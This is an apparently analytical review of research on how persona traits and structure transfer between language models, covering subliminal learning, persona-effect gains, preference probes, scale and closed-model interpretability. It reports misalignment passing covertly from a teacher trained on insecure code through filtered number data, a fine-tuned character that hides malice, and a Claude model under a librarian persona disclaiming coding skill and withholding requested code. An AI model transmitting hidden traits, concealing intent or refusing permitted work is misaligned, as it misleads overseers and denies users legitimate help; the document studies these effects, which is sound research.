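Subliminal learning shows how much can depend on two models sharing a base model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student began to prefer owls too.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) report in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that when the teacher and student were both copies of GPT-4.1 nano, the share of the student's answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Misalignment also passed through numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-4.1 teacher on insecure code and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A GPT-4.1 student trained on the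 rest gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as students of aligned teachers. Training on correct solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect (8%, against less than 1%).

The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. To make the test fair, Cloud and colleagues used only animal preferences that each model could pass on to its own copies. The only different models that influenced each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share an initialization.

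Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain the pattern. A version with squared error takes only a few steps. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each parameter. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher's parameters by a small step Δ, which changes its outputs by about J·Δ. The student starts from the same parameters and takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's:

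student's step = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ

The dot product of this step with Δ is η · ‖J·Δ‖², which cannot be negative. Unless it is zero, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. This holds for any outputs, whether they are numbers or sentences about owls.

The argument doesn't hold when the student starts from different parameters. The student then has a different matrix in place of J, and most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is unrelated to owls, so its step could point towards the teacher's Δ or away from it.

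### When traits cross between base models

According to the 2025 summary, the effect occurs only with a shared base model, but the 2026 paper also allows base models that behave very similarly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different base models.

The effect also depends on training choices within a single base model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained under its default system prompt named the wolf in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with that prompt, but in at most 13.1% when tested with no system prompt. The model's rate before training was 8.9%.

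Feng and colleagues dispute the peak. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. With about 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Adding different examples strengthened the effect, so they do not regard it as peculiar to LoRA. Either way, a failure to transfer a trait between two base models means little unless the same training settings can transfer it within each model. Nief and colleagues, for instance, found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

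Traits transfer between base models more easily when the teacher writes ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, a teacher that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions, and the researchers filter out answers that refer to it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can transfer across models when the queries cover a broad range of subjects.

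*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) suggests that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis might account for some weak transfer between model families. Feng and colleagues favour a simpler explanation, that the filtered answers still contain faint traces of the preference. People and language models can often identify the preference by reading the answers. I find their explanation more convincing for phantom transfer, since any model that understands English could pick up those traces, whatever its internal geometry. The weak transfer that Feng and colleagues found with number sequences is harder to explain by meaning, though.

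The failure of subliminal learning between different base models also doesn't show that their persona geometries differ. In the earlier example, models A and B arrange the pirate, the auditor and the toddler identically but use different coordinates. Number sequences from A could carry quirks of A's parameters that have no effect on B. Subliminal learning is therefore evidence of how closely two models' parameters match, which is a much stricter condition than having the same structure.

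Subliminal learning matters most within one company, where several products may be built from the same checkpoint. If one of these models is misaligned, training another on its outputs could make that model misaligned too, even if the outputs look harmless.

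## Persona effects that could be predicted but not borrowed

A misaligned persona can change a model's answers drastically. Most personas have smaller effects, such as making a model slightly more likely to recommend a savings account over a start-up. Zhou and colleagues measured these smaller effects in seven open models and tested whether the pattern in one model helps predict the pattern in another.

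They recorded answers but not activations, so their results can't show whether two models arrange personas in the same way. But effect transfer concerns the size of a persona's effect on behaviour, which is often what people want to know about a model nobody has measured. Because a model's answers depend on its activations, something inside two models must differ if the same persona changes their answers differently, though they may represent the persona the same way and use it differently.

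### Effects and gains

Each prompt contained a short statement about a person, a situation and two possible answers, A and B. The persona effect is the change in the log odds of A when the statement changes in one attribute, such as the person's tolerance for risk:

effect = log(p_A / p_B) for the first person − log(p_A / p_B) for the second

Here p_A and p_B are the model's probabilities for the two answers. If A has a probability of 0.8 for the risk-taker and 0.5 for the cautious person, the log odds are log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 and log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, so the effect is 1.39.

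The researchers measured every effect in two versions of each model, before and after post-training. A gain g is the multiplier that converts the earlier effect x into the later effect y:

y ≈ g · x

If risk tolerance had an effect of 0.7 before post-training and 1.4 afterwards, its gain is 2.

The study covered 57 attributes, including age, religion, sleep quality and social media use, and three tasks (opinions, decisions and judgements of other people's behaviour). The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They were OLMo-2, OLMo-3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, which is a separate post-training of the Llama 3.1 base model. The researchers estimated the gains from 181 questions and tested their predictions on 45 new ones, using this score:

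score = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Here ŷ is the predicted effect. Predicting that personas make no difference scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. A point is 0.01 on this scale.

### Four ways to predict a model's effects

Every method in the main comparison starts from the target's own effects before post-training, x. The methods differ in where the gains come from.

| Method | Prediction | Numbers fitted to the target's answers |
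|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | g · x, with the same g for everything | 1 |
| Refitting | g · x, with a separate g for each attribute and task | 171 |
| Borrowing with one amplitude | β · (source gain) · x | 1 |
| Borrowing with two parameters | (u + v · source gain) · x | 2 |

In OLMo-3, post-training strengthened persona effects in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. If post-training had strengthened or weakened every effect together, refitting would have been no better than shared scaling.

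Refitting scored higher than shared scaling in six of the seven models, and the improvement was statistically significant in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was small, however. In OLMo-3, refitting reduced the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds, or about 4%. Persona effects therefore change in a partly predictable way during post-training, but most of the predictive accuracy comes from the target's earlier effects and a single multiplier.

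### Borrowing gains from another model

Seven models give 42 source-target pairs. Borrowing with one amplitude predicted worse than shared scaling in 40 of them, significantly so in 29, and was never significantly better. The table shows each method's advantage over shared scaling in points, with the borrowing columns averaged over the six possible sources.

| Target | Refitting | Borrowing, one amplitude | Borrowing, two parameters |
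|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 3.1 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Tülu 3 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.2 | −3.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

OLMo-3 is the clearest case because it has the strongest pattern of its own. Refitting the gains for OLMo-3 worked significantly better than borrowing them from any of the six other models, whichever borrowing method the researchers used. The results for Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 are less informative, since even their own gains didn't really improve on shared scaling.

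Noisy measurements explain little of the failure. Gains estimated from different halves of the questions agreed well within a model, with reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.92, but the median correlation of gains between models was only 0.24. Borrowed gains usually did better than the same gains shuffled among the attributes, so the models' gains were not entirely unrelated, but the resemblance was too weak to improve predictions.

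The test can also detect useful borrowing. In a separate experiment with 16 attributes, Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the country named in the prompt. Gains from one country improved predictions for another in all five models they tested. In OLMo-3, the improvement was 2.55 points, compared with 2.65 for refitting.

Borrowing in either direction between Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 gave no significant improvement over shared scaling, although both models started post-training from identical weights. Post-training alone can therefore make persona effects develop differently. In the three models where the researchers could separate its stages, most of the uneven change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, scaled the effects more evenly.

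The effects transferred between models better than the gains did. Multiplying another model's effects after post-training by one fitted number gave a median score of 0.47. Some of this agreement probably reflects common sense, because any model that can interpret the question should predict that a risk-taker will prefer the riskier option. The target model's own effects before post-training, rescaled the same way, predicted better, scoring 0.62 to 0.79. The one exception was using Tülu 3 to predict Llama 3.1, which scored 0.70.

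Effects therefore transfer between these models to some extent, but too weakly to replace measurements of the target. The losses from borrowing gains persisted when the researchers used chat prompts, reversed the order of the answers or wrote new questions. However, all of these tests used forced choices in small models. A gain also cannot describe an effect that is absent before post-training, because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

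### When calibration looks like transfer

Borrowing with two parameters avoids the losses because setting v to 0 removes the source from the formula, leaving shared scaling. The median improvement over shared scaling across the 42 combinations was just 0.03 points.

Predictions for OLMo-3 score about 0.626 on average with gains borrowed from other models, and 0.624 with shared scaling, which uses no other model. Almost all of that score therefore comes from calibration, meaning the numbers fitted to OLMo-3's own answers. A researcher who left out the comparison with shared scaling could easily report the 0.626 as successful transfer.

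Research on activations can run into the same problem. Lu and colleagues searched for the best layers and threshold for activation capping in each model separately, which was reasonable because each model also had its own Assistant Axis. But if someone capped Llama with an axis borrowed from Qwen and ran a similar search, the search could find a setting that happens to reduce harmful answers. A fair control would send a random direction through the same map and search its settings just as thoroughly. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text, so their retention figures for probes and steering vectors are less exposed to this problem.

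Zhou and colleagues also tested a compromise between borrowing and refitting. They estimated new gains from the target's answers, with a penalty that pulled the estimates towards the source's gains. In this test, they changed the prompts but not the models. Borrowing with two parameters usually beat the compromise when there were eight questions per attribute, but the compromise did better in all 12 settings when there were 64.

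Pulling the estimates towards a single common gain worked about as well as pulling them towards the source's pattern, so the source's pattern added no detectable benefit. The penalty helped by keeping the estimates from following noise. At 64 questions per attribute, the approach takes about 36,700 prompts per model, half for the version before post-training and half for the version after.

### How a shared mean inflates similarity

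Two lists of gains can look almost identical even when borrowing one to predict the other makes the predictions worse. Suppose that only two attributes matter:

| Attribute | Source gain | Target gain |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Religion | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The cosine between the two lists is (1.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 0.9²) = 1.98 / 2.02, or 0.98. It is this high only because all four gains are close to 1. Post-training strengthened the effect of age in the source and weakened it in the target, and did the opposite for religion. If we subtract the mean of 1 from every gain, the lists become (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), and their cosine is −1.

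Suppose both effects were 1 before post-training. Shared scaling predicts 1 for each and is wrong by 0.1 each time. Borrowing with the best amplitude predicts 1.08 for age and 0.88 for religion, which are wrong by 0.18 and 0.22. Borrowing's total squared error is about four times that of shared scaling, despite the similarity of 0.98.

The same thing happened with real gains. The researchers changed both the wording of the prompts and the examples in them, then compared each model's new gains with its old ones. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.99 before they subtracted the shared mean and 0.15 to 0.63 afterwards. When they changed only the wording, refitting the gains beat borrowing the old ones with one amplitude in all six models. Changing only the examples did less harm, and the old gains often remained useful.

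Several similarity figures in persona research are open to this problem, though not all of them.

| Figure | What it removes first | Exposure to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between raw role vectors | Nothing | High |
| Cosine between persona vectors | What responses with and without the trait share | Partial |
| Cosine between role vectors, after subtracting the average role | What all the roles share | Low |
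| Correlation between role loadings | The average role and the average loading | Low |
| CKA | The average activation | Low |

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) avoids the problem for role vectors by subtracting the average of its 275 roles, but uses its seven trait directions without subtracting their average. Those traits include evil, impolite and apathetic, which all lead away from the default Assistant, so their vectors could have high cosines for that reason alone. Similarly, cosines above 0.8 between misalignment directions could partly reflect a change that any fine-tuning would cause.

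Another measurement by Yoo and colleagues suggests how much the method of building a vector can contribute to the result. In each language, they built an Assistant vector by contrasting the Assistant with five other characters.

| Languages | Cosine with the English version of the vector | Cosine with the Assistant Axis in the same language |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.918 | 0.771 |
| Medium-resource | 0.860 | 0.737 |
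| Low-resource | 0.713 | 0.596 |

In all three groups, the same recipe in two languages gave more similar vectors than two recipes in the same language. Some of the agreement between languages may come from using the same five characters each time. A researcher could check this by comparing the English Assistant vector with a Swahili vector for some other character. If that cosine were also around 0.7, the figure for low-resource languages would be weak evidence about the Assistant.

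Correlations between role loadings, such as the 0.92 for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, already subtract the mean. But the contrast between ghosts and consultants could dominate these correlations in a similar way.

Removing the mean isn't always right. If post-training doubles every persona effect in two models, the models have something real in common, and centring would hide it. Zhou and colleagues therefore rely on predictions for new questions rather than treating any particular correlation as proof of transfer. These predictions show whether the shared part or the differences matter for the purpose at hand.

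Even an accurate measure of geometry may not predict behaviour. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared three sets of traits in three model families. Vectors for traits from the standard personality frameworks were nearly orthogonal, while those from an improvised list overlapped considerably. The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of model, which is another reason to be cautious when models given the same list look alike.

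The researchers then removed the remaining overlap, and the models' behaviour hardly changed. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports a similar result for the Big Five personality traits in Llama and Mistral models. Steering one trait still changed others once their vectors no longer overlapped. Two models could therefore have the same angles between their persona vectors and still respond differently to steering.

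### One trait with several directions

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors while a model played different personas, as well as from the default Assistant, which researchers normally use. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended on which persona was active. The more the vectors differed, the more their steering effects differed, and the more probe performance varied. This challenges the assumption, usually made when comparing models, that each model has one direction per trait.

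This complicates structure transfer, because two companies' default Assistants are different characters. If their assertiveness vectors differ, the models may arrange traits differently, or each vector may reflect the character active during extraction. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having both models play the same personas and comparing the vectors for each persona.

An attribute's effect on a model's answers also depends on the rest of the persona. When Zhou and colleagues changed one attribute inside a full biography, its effect in base models was only 2% to 10% as large as when the attribute appeared alone. An effect measured with a one-line persona is therefore a poor predictor of the effect in a detailed one, even within the same model.

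In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what personas share. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict these preferences from its activations. They did this for the default Assistant and six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character.

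A probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences with an average correlation of about 0.44. In all 42 combinations, it did better than assuming that both personas liked the same tasks. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, yet the Assistant's probe predicted them at 0.24 when applied to the evil character's activations. The probe must therefore have detected something about what the active persona favoured. But probes were also biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among the six prompted personas, their predictions matched the training persona's preferences (0.67) better than those of the persona they were supposed to predict (0.43).

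Although the probes partly transferred, their weights were almost unrelated. The average cosine between two personas' probes was 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. Gilg and colleagues warn against concluding that the personas use different features, because probes with different weights can give the same readings.

For example, suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one coordinate and by 0.1 along another, independently. The probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92. But the first coordinate contributes about 10 to each reading and the second only about 0.5, so the two probes' readings have a correlation of 0.995. Probes with a low cosine can therefore give similar readings, and probes with a high cosine can give different ones.

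The low cosines may still be meaningful. When the researchers retrained the Assistant's probe without one source of tasks, its cosine with the original probe was 0.71 to 0.96. Those probes should be more similar because they came from the same persona and shared most of their training tasks, but the gap between their cosines and the low ones is large.

Steering provides stronger evidence of a shared mechanism. The researchers added the Assistant's preference direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. As they raised the steering strength from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that the prompted personas chose the first task rose from about 5% to 95% on average. In open-ended answers, the same direction made the evil character more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. A direction's effect can therefore depend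 on the active persona, so a test with the default Assistant could miss a harmful effect.

Training a probe on several personas may help. With the total fixed at 2,000 training tasks, going from one persona to four raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71. A monitoring probe trained only on the default Assistant is probably weaker than it needs to be.

The preference probes transferred much less well when Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B into a sadist. Probes predicted preferences well within each version of the model, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. When a probe trained on one version was tested on the other, the correlations were −0.10 and 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Assistant's probe partly carried over to characters fine-tuned into the weights, including one trained to hide malice. The researchers suggest that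 larger models may keep different personas' preferences more separate, but the two experiments also used different model families and fine-tuning data.

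## From open-weight models to an unseen frontier model

Most of the persona measurements described so far come from open-weight models, but researchers often state their conclusions about language models in general. Lu and colleagues measured three models and concluded that "language models" probably have an Assistant Axis. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as an individual mind in a language model, calls persona space low-dimensional based on the same three models.

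Applying such results to an unseen model is a sampling problem. The strength of the inference depends on how many independent observations there are and on whether the new model belongs to the same population as the measured ones.

### The models measured so far

The table lists the main models from which researchers have extracted persona vectors, in order of size.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Released | What researchers measured |
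|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Ai2 | 7 billion | 2025 | 4 traits during training |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Alibaba | 7 billion | 2024 | 385 personality scales |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 8 billion | 2024 | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination |
| Apertus-8B | Swiss AI Initiative | 8 billion | 2025 | 4 traits during training |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 8 billion | 2025 | 53 traits |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepSeek | 14 billion | 2025 | 8 personas |
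| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | about 20 billion | 2025 | 53 traits |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google | 27 billion | 2024 | 275 roles, 240 traits |
| Qwen 3 32B | Alibaba | 32 billion | 2025 | 275 roles, 240 traits |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 2024 | 275 roles, 240 traits |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | Meta | 90 billion | 2024 | Personas described in increasing detail |

At least one larger model belongs on the list. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) extracted a vector for each prompted persona from a model with 94 layers and a width of 4,096. Those figures match Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion per token. Fine-tuning the model on insecure code barely changed the number of dimensions along which its personas varied, except in the last few layers, where it fell more clearly.

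Researchers keep returning to the same models, so there are fewer models than papers. For example, the 385 personality scales, some of Anthropic's first persona vectors and the altruism vector in *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) all came from Qwen 2.5-7B.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that persona vectors moved closer together as the descriptions became more detailed. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between them fell from 14.38 when the prompt gave only age and gender to 5.41 at the most detailed level. The vectors also moved closer together in a 90-billion-parameter Llama model, and the paper concludes that the effect does not depend on architecture or scale. Two models are a small sample for such a broad claim, and these two are too close in size for a comparison between them to show anything about scale.

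### How frontier models differ

The most obvious difference is size. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, but *Thousand-dimensional structure* (Africa and Irving, 2026), a post from the research organisation Resolution, puts modern language models at trillions of parameters. That is more than ten times as large as the largest model in the table.

Frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning, in which they are rewarded for succeeding at tasks such as programming. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes the assistant much as the persona selection model does, but adds that this account is more likely to hold for fine-tuning on instructions than for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One reply to the post argues that heavy reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks gives the model a central character unlike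 those in its training text, although it can still play those characters. If so, the wider arrangement of characters might carry over to a frontier model, but not the Assistant's position in it.

Many frontier models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but Lu and colleagues switched off reasoning in the only model they studied that had it. The evidence from reasoning models is thin but mildly encouraging. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracted eight persona vectors from each of three reasoning models and one ordinary model. The vectors' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions they cover, was between 1.85 and 3.74 out of a possible 8. The persona directions in these models therefore overlap a good deal, though a component common to all eight vectors would produce the same result. At least one of the three reasoning models, the DeepSeek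 model in the table, learned to reason mainly by imitating a larger model's transcripts, so it has not had the long reinforcement learning that makes frontier models different.

The same paper found that an "explorer" persona appeared in the middle of the reasoning models' responses but was almost absent from that part of the ordinary model's responses. The standard recipe averages over a whole response, so it could blur together several personas that a reasoning model adopts in turn.

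Companies also give their models character in different ways. According to Africa and Irving, xAI puts some of Grok's character in its system prompts, OpenAI trains its models to reason over a written specification, and Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training. These methods could affect persona geometry differently. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only move the model within its existing persona space, whereas training can reshape that space.

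### What three successes are worth

A simple calculation illustrates how much these differences matter, though it reduces a complicated question about geometry to a yes or no.

Count a model as a success if its first role component separates Assistant-like roles from fantastical ones. Suppose that every model in some population has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before anyone looks, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After s successes in n models, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next model succeeds:

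chance = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Gemma, Qwen and Llama all succeeded, so s and n are both 3 and the chance is 4/5. But the three models learned from overlapping text and answered identical prompts. If they therefore count as a single observation, s and n are both 1 and the chance is 2/3. The correct chance is probably in between. A standard correction for correlated observations divides n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is their correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the three models count as 1.5 observations and the chance is about 0.71.

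The definition of success matters just as much. If success required a second component that runs from collective to individual roles, Qwen and Llama would succeed and Gemma would fail, which gives 3/5.

All of these figures assume that the next model comes from the same population, which is the point in dispute. Let q be the probability that it does. If it doesn't, the three results are uninformative and the chance returns to 1/2, which is what Laplace's rule gives before any observations. Then:

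chance = q · 4/5 + (1 − q) · 1/2

With q = 1/2, the chance is 0.65. Suppose researchers measure thirty more open models of the same kind and all succeed. Laplace's rule gives a chance of 34/35 for the next model in that population, but the chance for the frontier model rises only to 0.74. It could never exceed 0.75, however many such models researchers measured.

The starting assumption is also debatable. Someone who thinks human writing largely determines persona structure would start well above 1/2, while someone who expects reinforcement learning to reshape it might start below. But the calculation shows where new measurements would help most. One large open model that has gone through long reinforcement learning would be more informative than ten more models with 8 billion parameters, because it would provide evidence about q.

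### Does persona structure survive scale?

Readers discussing Africa and Irving's post disagreed about how model size affects persona structure. One worried that a personality vector that is low-dimensional in a small model might not be in a large one, since many pretraining ideas work only at small scale. This reader wanted a scaling law for personas, a formula that predicts how their structure changes with model size. Another suspected that clean structure is more coherent in larger models, because several recent interpretability methods seem to work better on Claude than on open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters.

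Neither reader offered evidence about personas specifically. The comparison with Claude also doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between companies, and at least one of the methods was developed on Claude.

Africa and Irving hope for a structure with about a thousand dimensions, far more than the handful in published persona studies but far fewer than a model's parameters. They also argue that the structure cannot stay the same indefinitely, because pretraining produces a space of human-level behaviour and a superintelligent model would need a different one. Further training might erase the original structure, though they think a model's starting point could still influence where it ends up.

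In the three models that Lu and colleagues measured, the number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance among roles rose with model size, from 4 in Gemma to 19 in Llama. This is only a hint of a trend, because three numbers would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the models come from three families. The rise was also much smaller for traits. Even 19 components is few for a model whose activations have 8,192 dimensions, so the trend, if real, would suggest that the structure gains dimensions in larger models without disappearing.

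No published study appears to have measured persona geometry across the sizes of a single family. The nearest ones measured behaviour:

| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Systematic Analysis* | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion | Personas kept affecting instruction following at every size, but affected reasoning less in larger models |
| *PERSONA* | Qwen2.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion | Steered answers beat unsteered ones 78.4%, 83.4% and 85.4% of the time |
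| *Beyond Static Personas* | Qwen3, 0.6, 8 and 14 billion | Some existing methods worked better at 8 billion than at 14 billion |

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) suggests that an effect measured in a small model could overestimate the effect on a larger model's reasoning. Scores in *PERSONA* (2026) rose steadily with model size, which seems encouraging for persona vectors in large models, but the highest score, 90.8%, came from a newer Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters. A model's generation therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) introduces a steering method that improved steadily with size, so the irregular results may come from the older methods rather than the models.

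The missing study would be fairly cheap. Alibaba has released dense Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a researcher could run the same roles and questions through each. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* uses a suitable measure of dimensionality, the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance of the persona vectors along component i. If three components have variances of 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 100 / 66, or about 1.5. If all three variances are equal, the ratio is 3.

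If persona structure breaks down with scale, the ratio should keep rising as the models grow. If the structure becomes cleaner, loadings from two independent sets of prompts should agree better in the larger models. Both could happen, since a larger model might distinguish more kinds of character and represent each one more consistently. A result from one model family would still need checking in another, particularly because developers often train their small models on the outputs of their large ones.

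### What laboratories report from inside closed models

Some developers have published measurements of their own closed models. OpenAI reported persona features in GPT-4o, and Anthropic has since published two studies of Claude that come close to measuring persona geometry.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions that represent emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the summary in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), related emotions have similar representations, and the main axes roughly correspond to valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited). Steering along these directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's.

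This is the best evidence that a closed model's character-related vectors have a familiar arrangement, since psychologists have long used the same two axes to describe human emotion. But a resemblance to people is weaker evidence about other models than it looks, as with the personality scales in Qwen 2.5-7B. To show that Claude's emotion vectors are arranged like those of an open model, researchers would need to compare the distances between the vectors in both models, using the same texts.

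Anthropic has not released the stories it used to extract the directions, so *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the procedure on other stories. It also replaced the language model with averages of static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. These averages also identified the emotion in a story, even when the writer was forbidden to name it. A story about a desperate man, for example, contains many words that often appear near "desperate". Directions built from the stories did better than the vectors for the emotion words alone, but only by 0.04 to 0.13 on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

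Some of the geometry may therefore come from vocabulary, just as shared wording might explain part of the agreement on the Assistant Axis. But the word-vector result does not explain why steering changes Claude's behaviour, because word vectors alone do not produce behaviour.

The second study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers compute how a small change in an activation h changes the final layer's activations, and average this over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. They then normalise J·h and multiply it by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. The lens thus gives each word or fragment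 a direction in the layer's activation space. The J-space consists of the activations that can be built by combining a few of these directions, typically no more than 25.

The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to play one of 40 characters, from a demon to a parent, and read the lens at the point where its reply begins. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly. They did not rank highly when the system prompt identified the model as Claude, and never did in the base model given the same transcripts. They also appeared in 12 long conversations in which the assistant drifted out of character. So Sonnet 4.5 seems to distinguish its default character from other roles internally, as Gemma, Qwen and Llama do.

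That is a much weaker finding than an Assistant Axis. The experiment does not show how the 40 characters are arranged or whether a single direction separates them from Claude. The J-space also accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, while role vectors average the whole activation. This difference could explain why the distinction was missing from Claude's base model even though Gemma's base model had nearly the same role components as its finished version. Another explanation is that post-training changes Claude more than it changes Gemma.

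The study also has a little evidence about model size. In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", which changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, random swaps changed the answer as intended in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This fits the expectation that structure gets cleaner with scale, at least up to a point, but the concepts were animals and countries rather than characters. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues list the effect of model size as unknown.

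### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check these methods but not the results for Claude. Anthropic released the code and prompts for the J-lens, and the public website Neuronpedia runs the lens on open models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, and Yoo and colleagues used the lens to interpret Assistant Axes in Qwen 3 32B. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. Experts can judge the paper's reasoning, but they would need Claude's activations to confirm a number such as the 70%.

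Anyone with an account can test how a closed model behaves. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave the same biographical personas to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then their developers' flagship models. Each model attempted 12 programming tasks five times under each of four system prompts: no persona, a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian called Linnea. The librarian's biography did not mention code or tell the model to refuse anything.

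| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed, no persona | 92% | 97% |
| Tests passed, librarian | 67% | 95% |
| Librarian answers that disclaimed programming skill | 55 of 60 | 0 of 59 |
| Librarian answers with no code | 12 of 60 | 0 of 59 |
| Change in answer length, minimalist engineer | −30% | −25% |

In one answer, Opus told the user they had the wrong desk and offered to find books on data structures, while GPT-5.5 wrote the code.

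The share of tests passed fell by 25 percentage points in Opus but by only about 2 in GPT-5.5, so the Opus result would have been a poor predictor of the GPT-5.5 result. The minimalist engineer had a more similar effect on both models, but his biography states that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', which a model could treat as an instruction. Effects may therefore transfer better when the prompt states the behaviour than when the model has to infer it from a character.

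The result needs replicating. Salomon and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, but they decided how to count disclaimers and refusals after seeing the answers. When they accounted for variation between tasks, the difference between the models in tests passed was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116), although the difference in answer length remained. They also tried only one persona from outside engineering.

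Even a solid replication would be evidence only about whether the effect transfers. Both models could place the librarian in the same position relative to other characters, while Opus gives more weight to the system prompt. Salomon and colleagues mention this explanation along with heavier training for role-play, but their data can't distinguish between the two.

A model can also have an internal conflict that doesn't show in its text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues started Sonnet 4.5's answers with a choice that went against its preferences. The word "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for the choice it had been given in 88% of cases.

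### Four cheap tests for a new model

A developer with a new model could test each kind of transfer in turn, and most of the tests would take very little compute compared with training.

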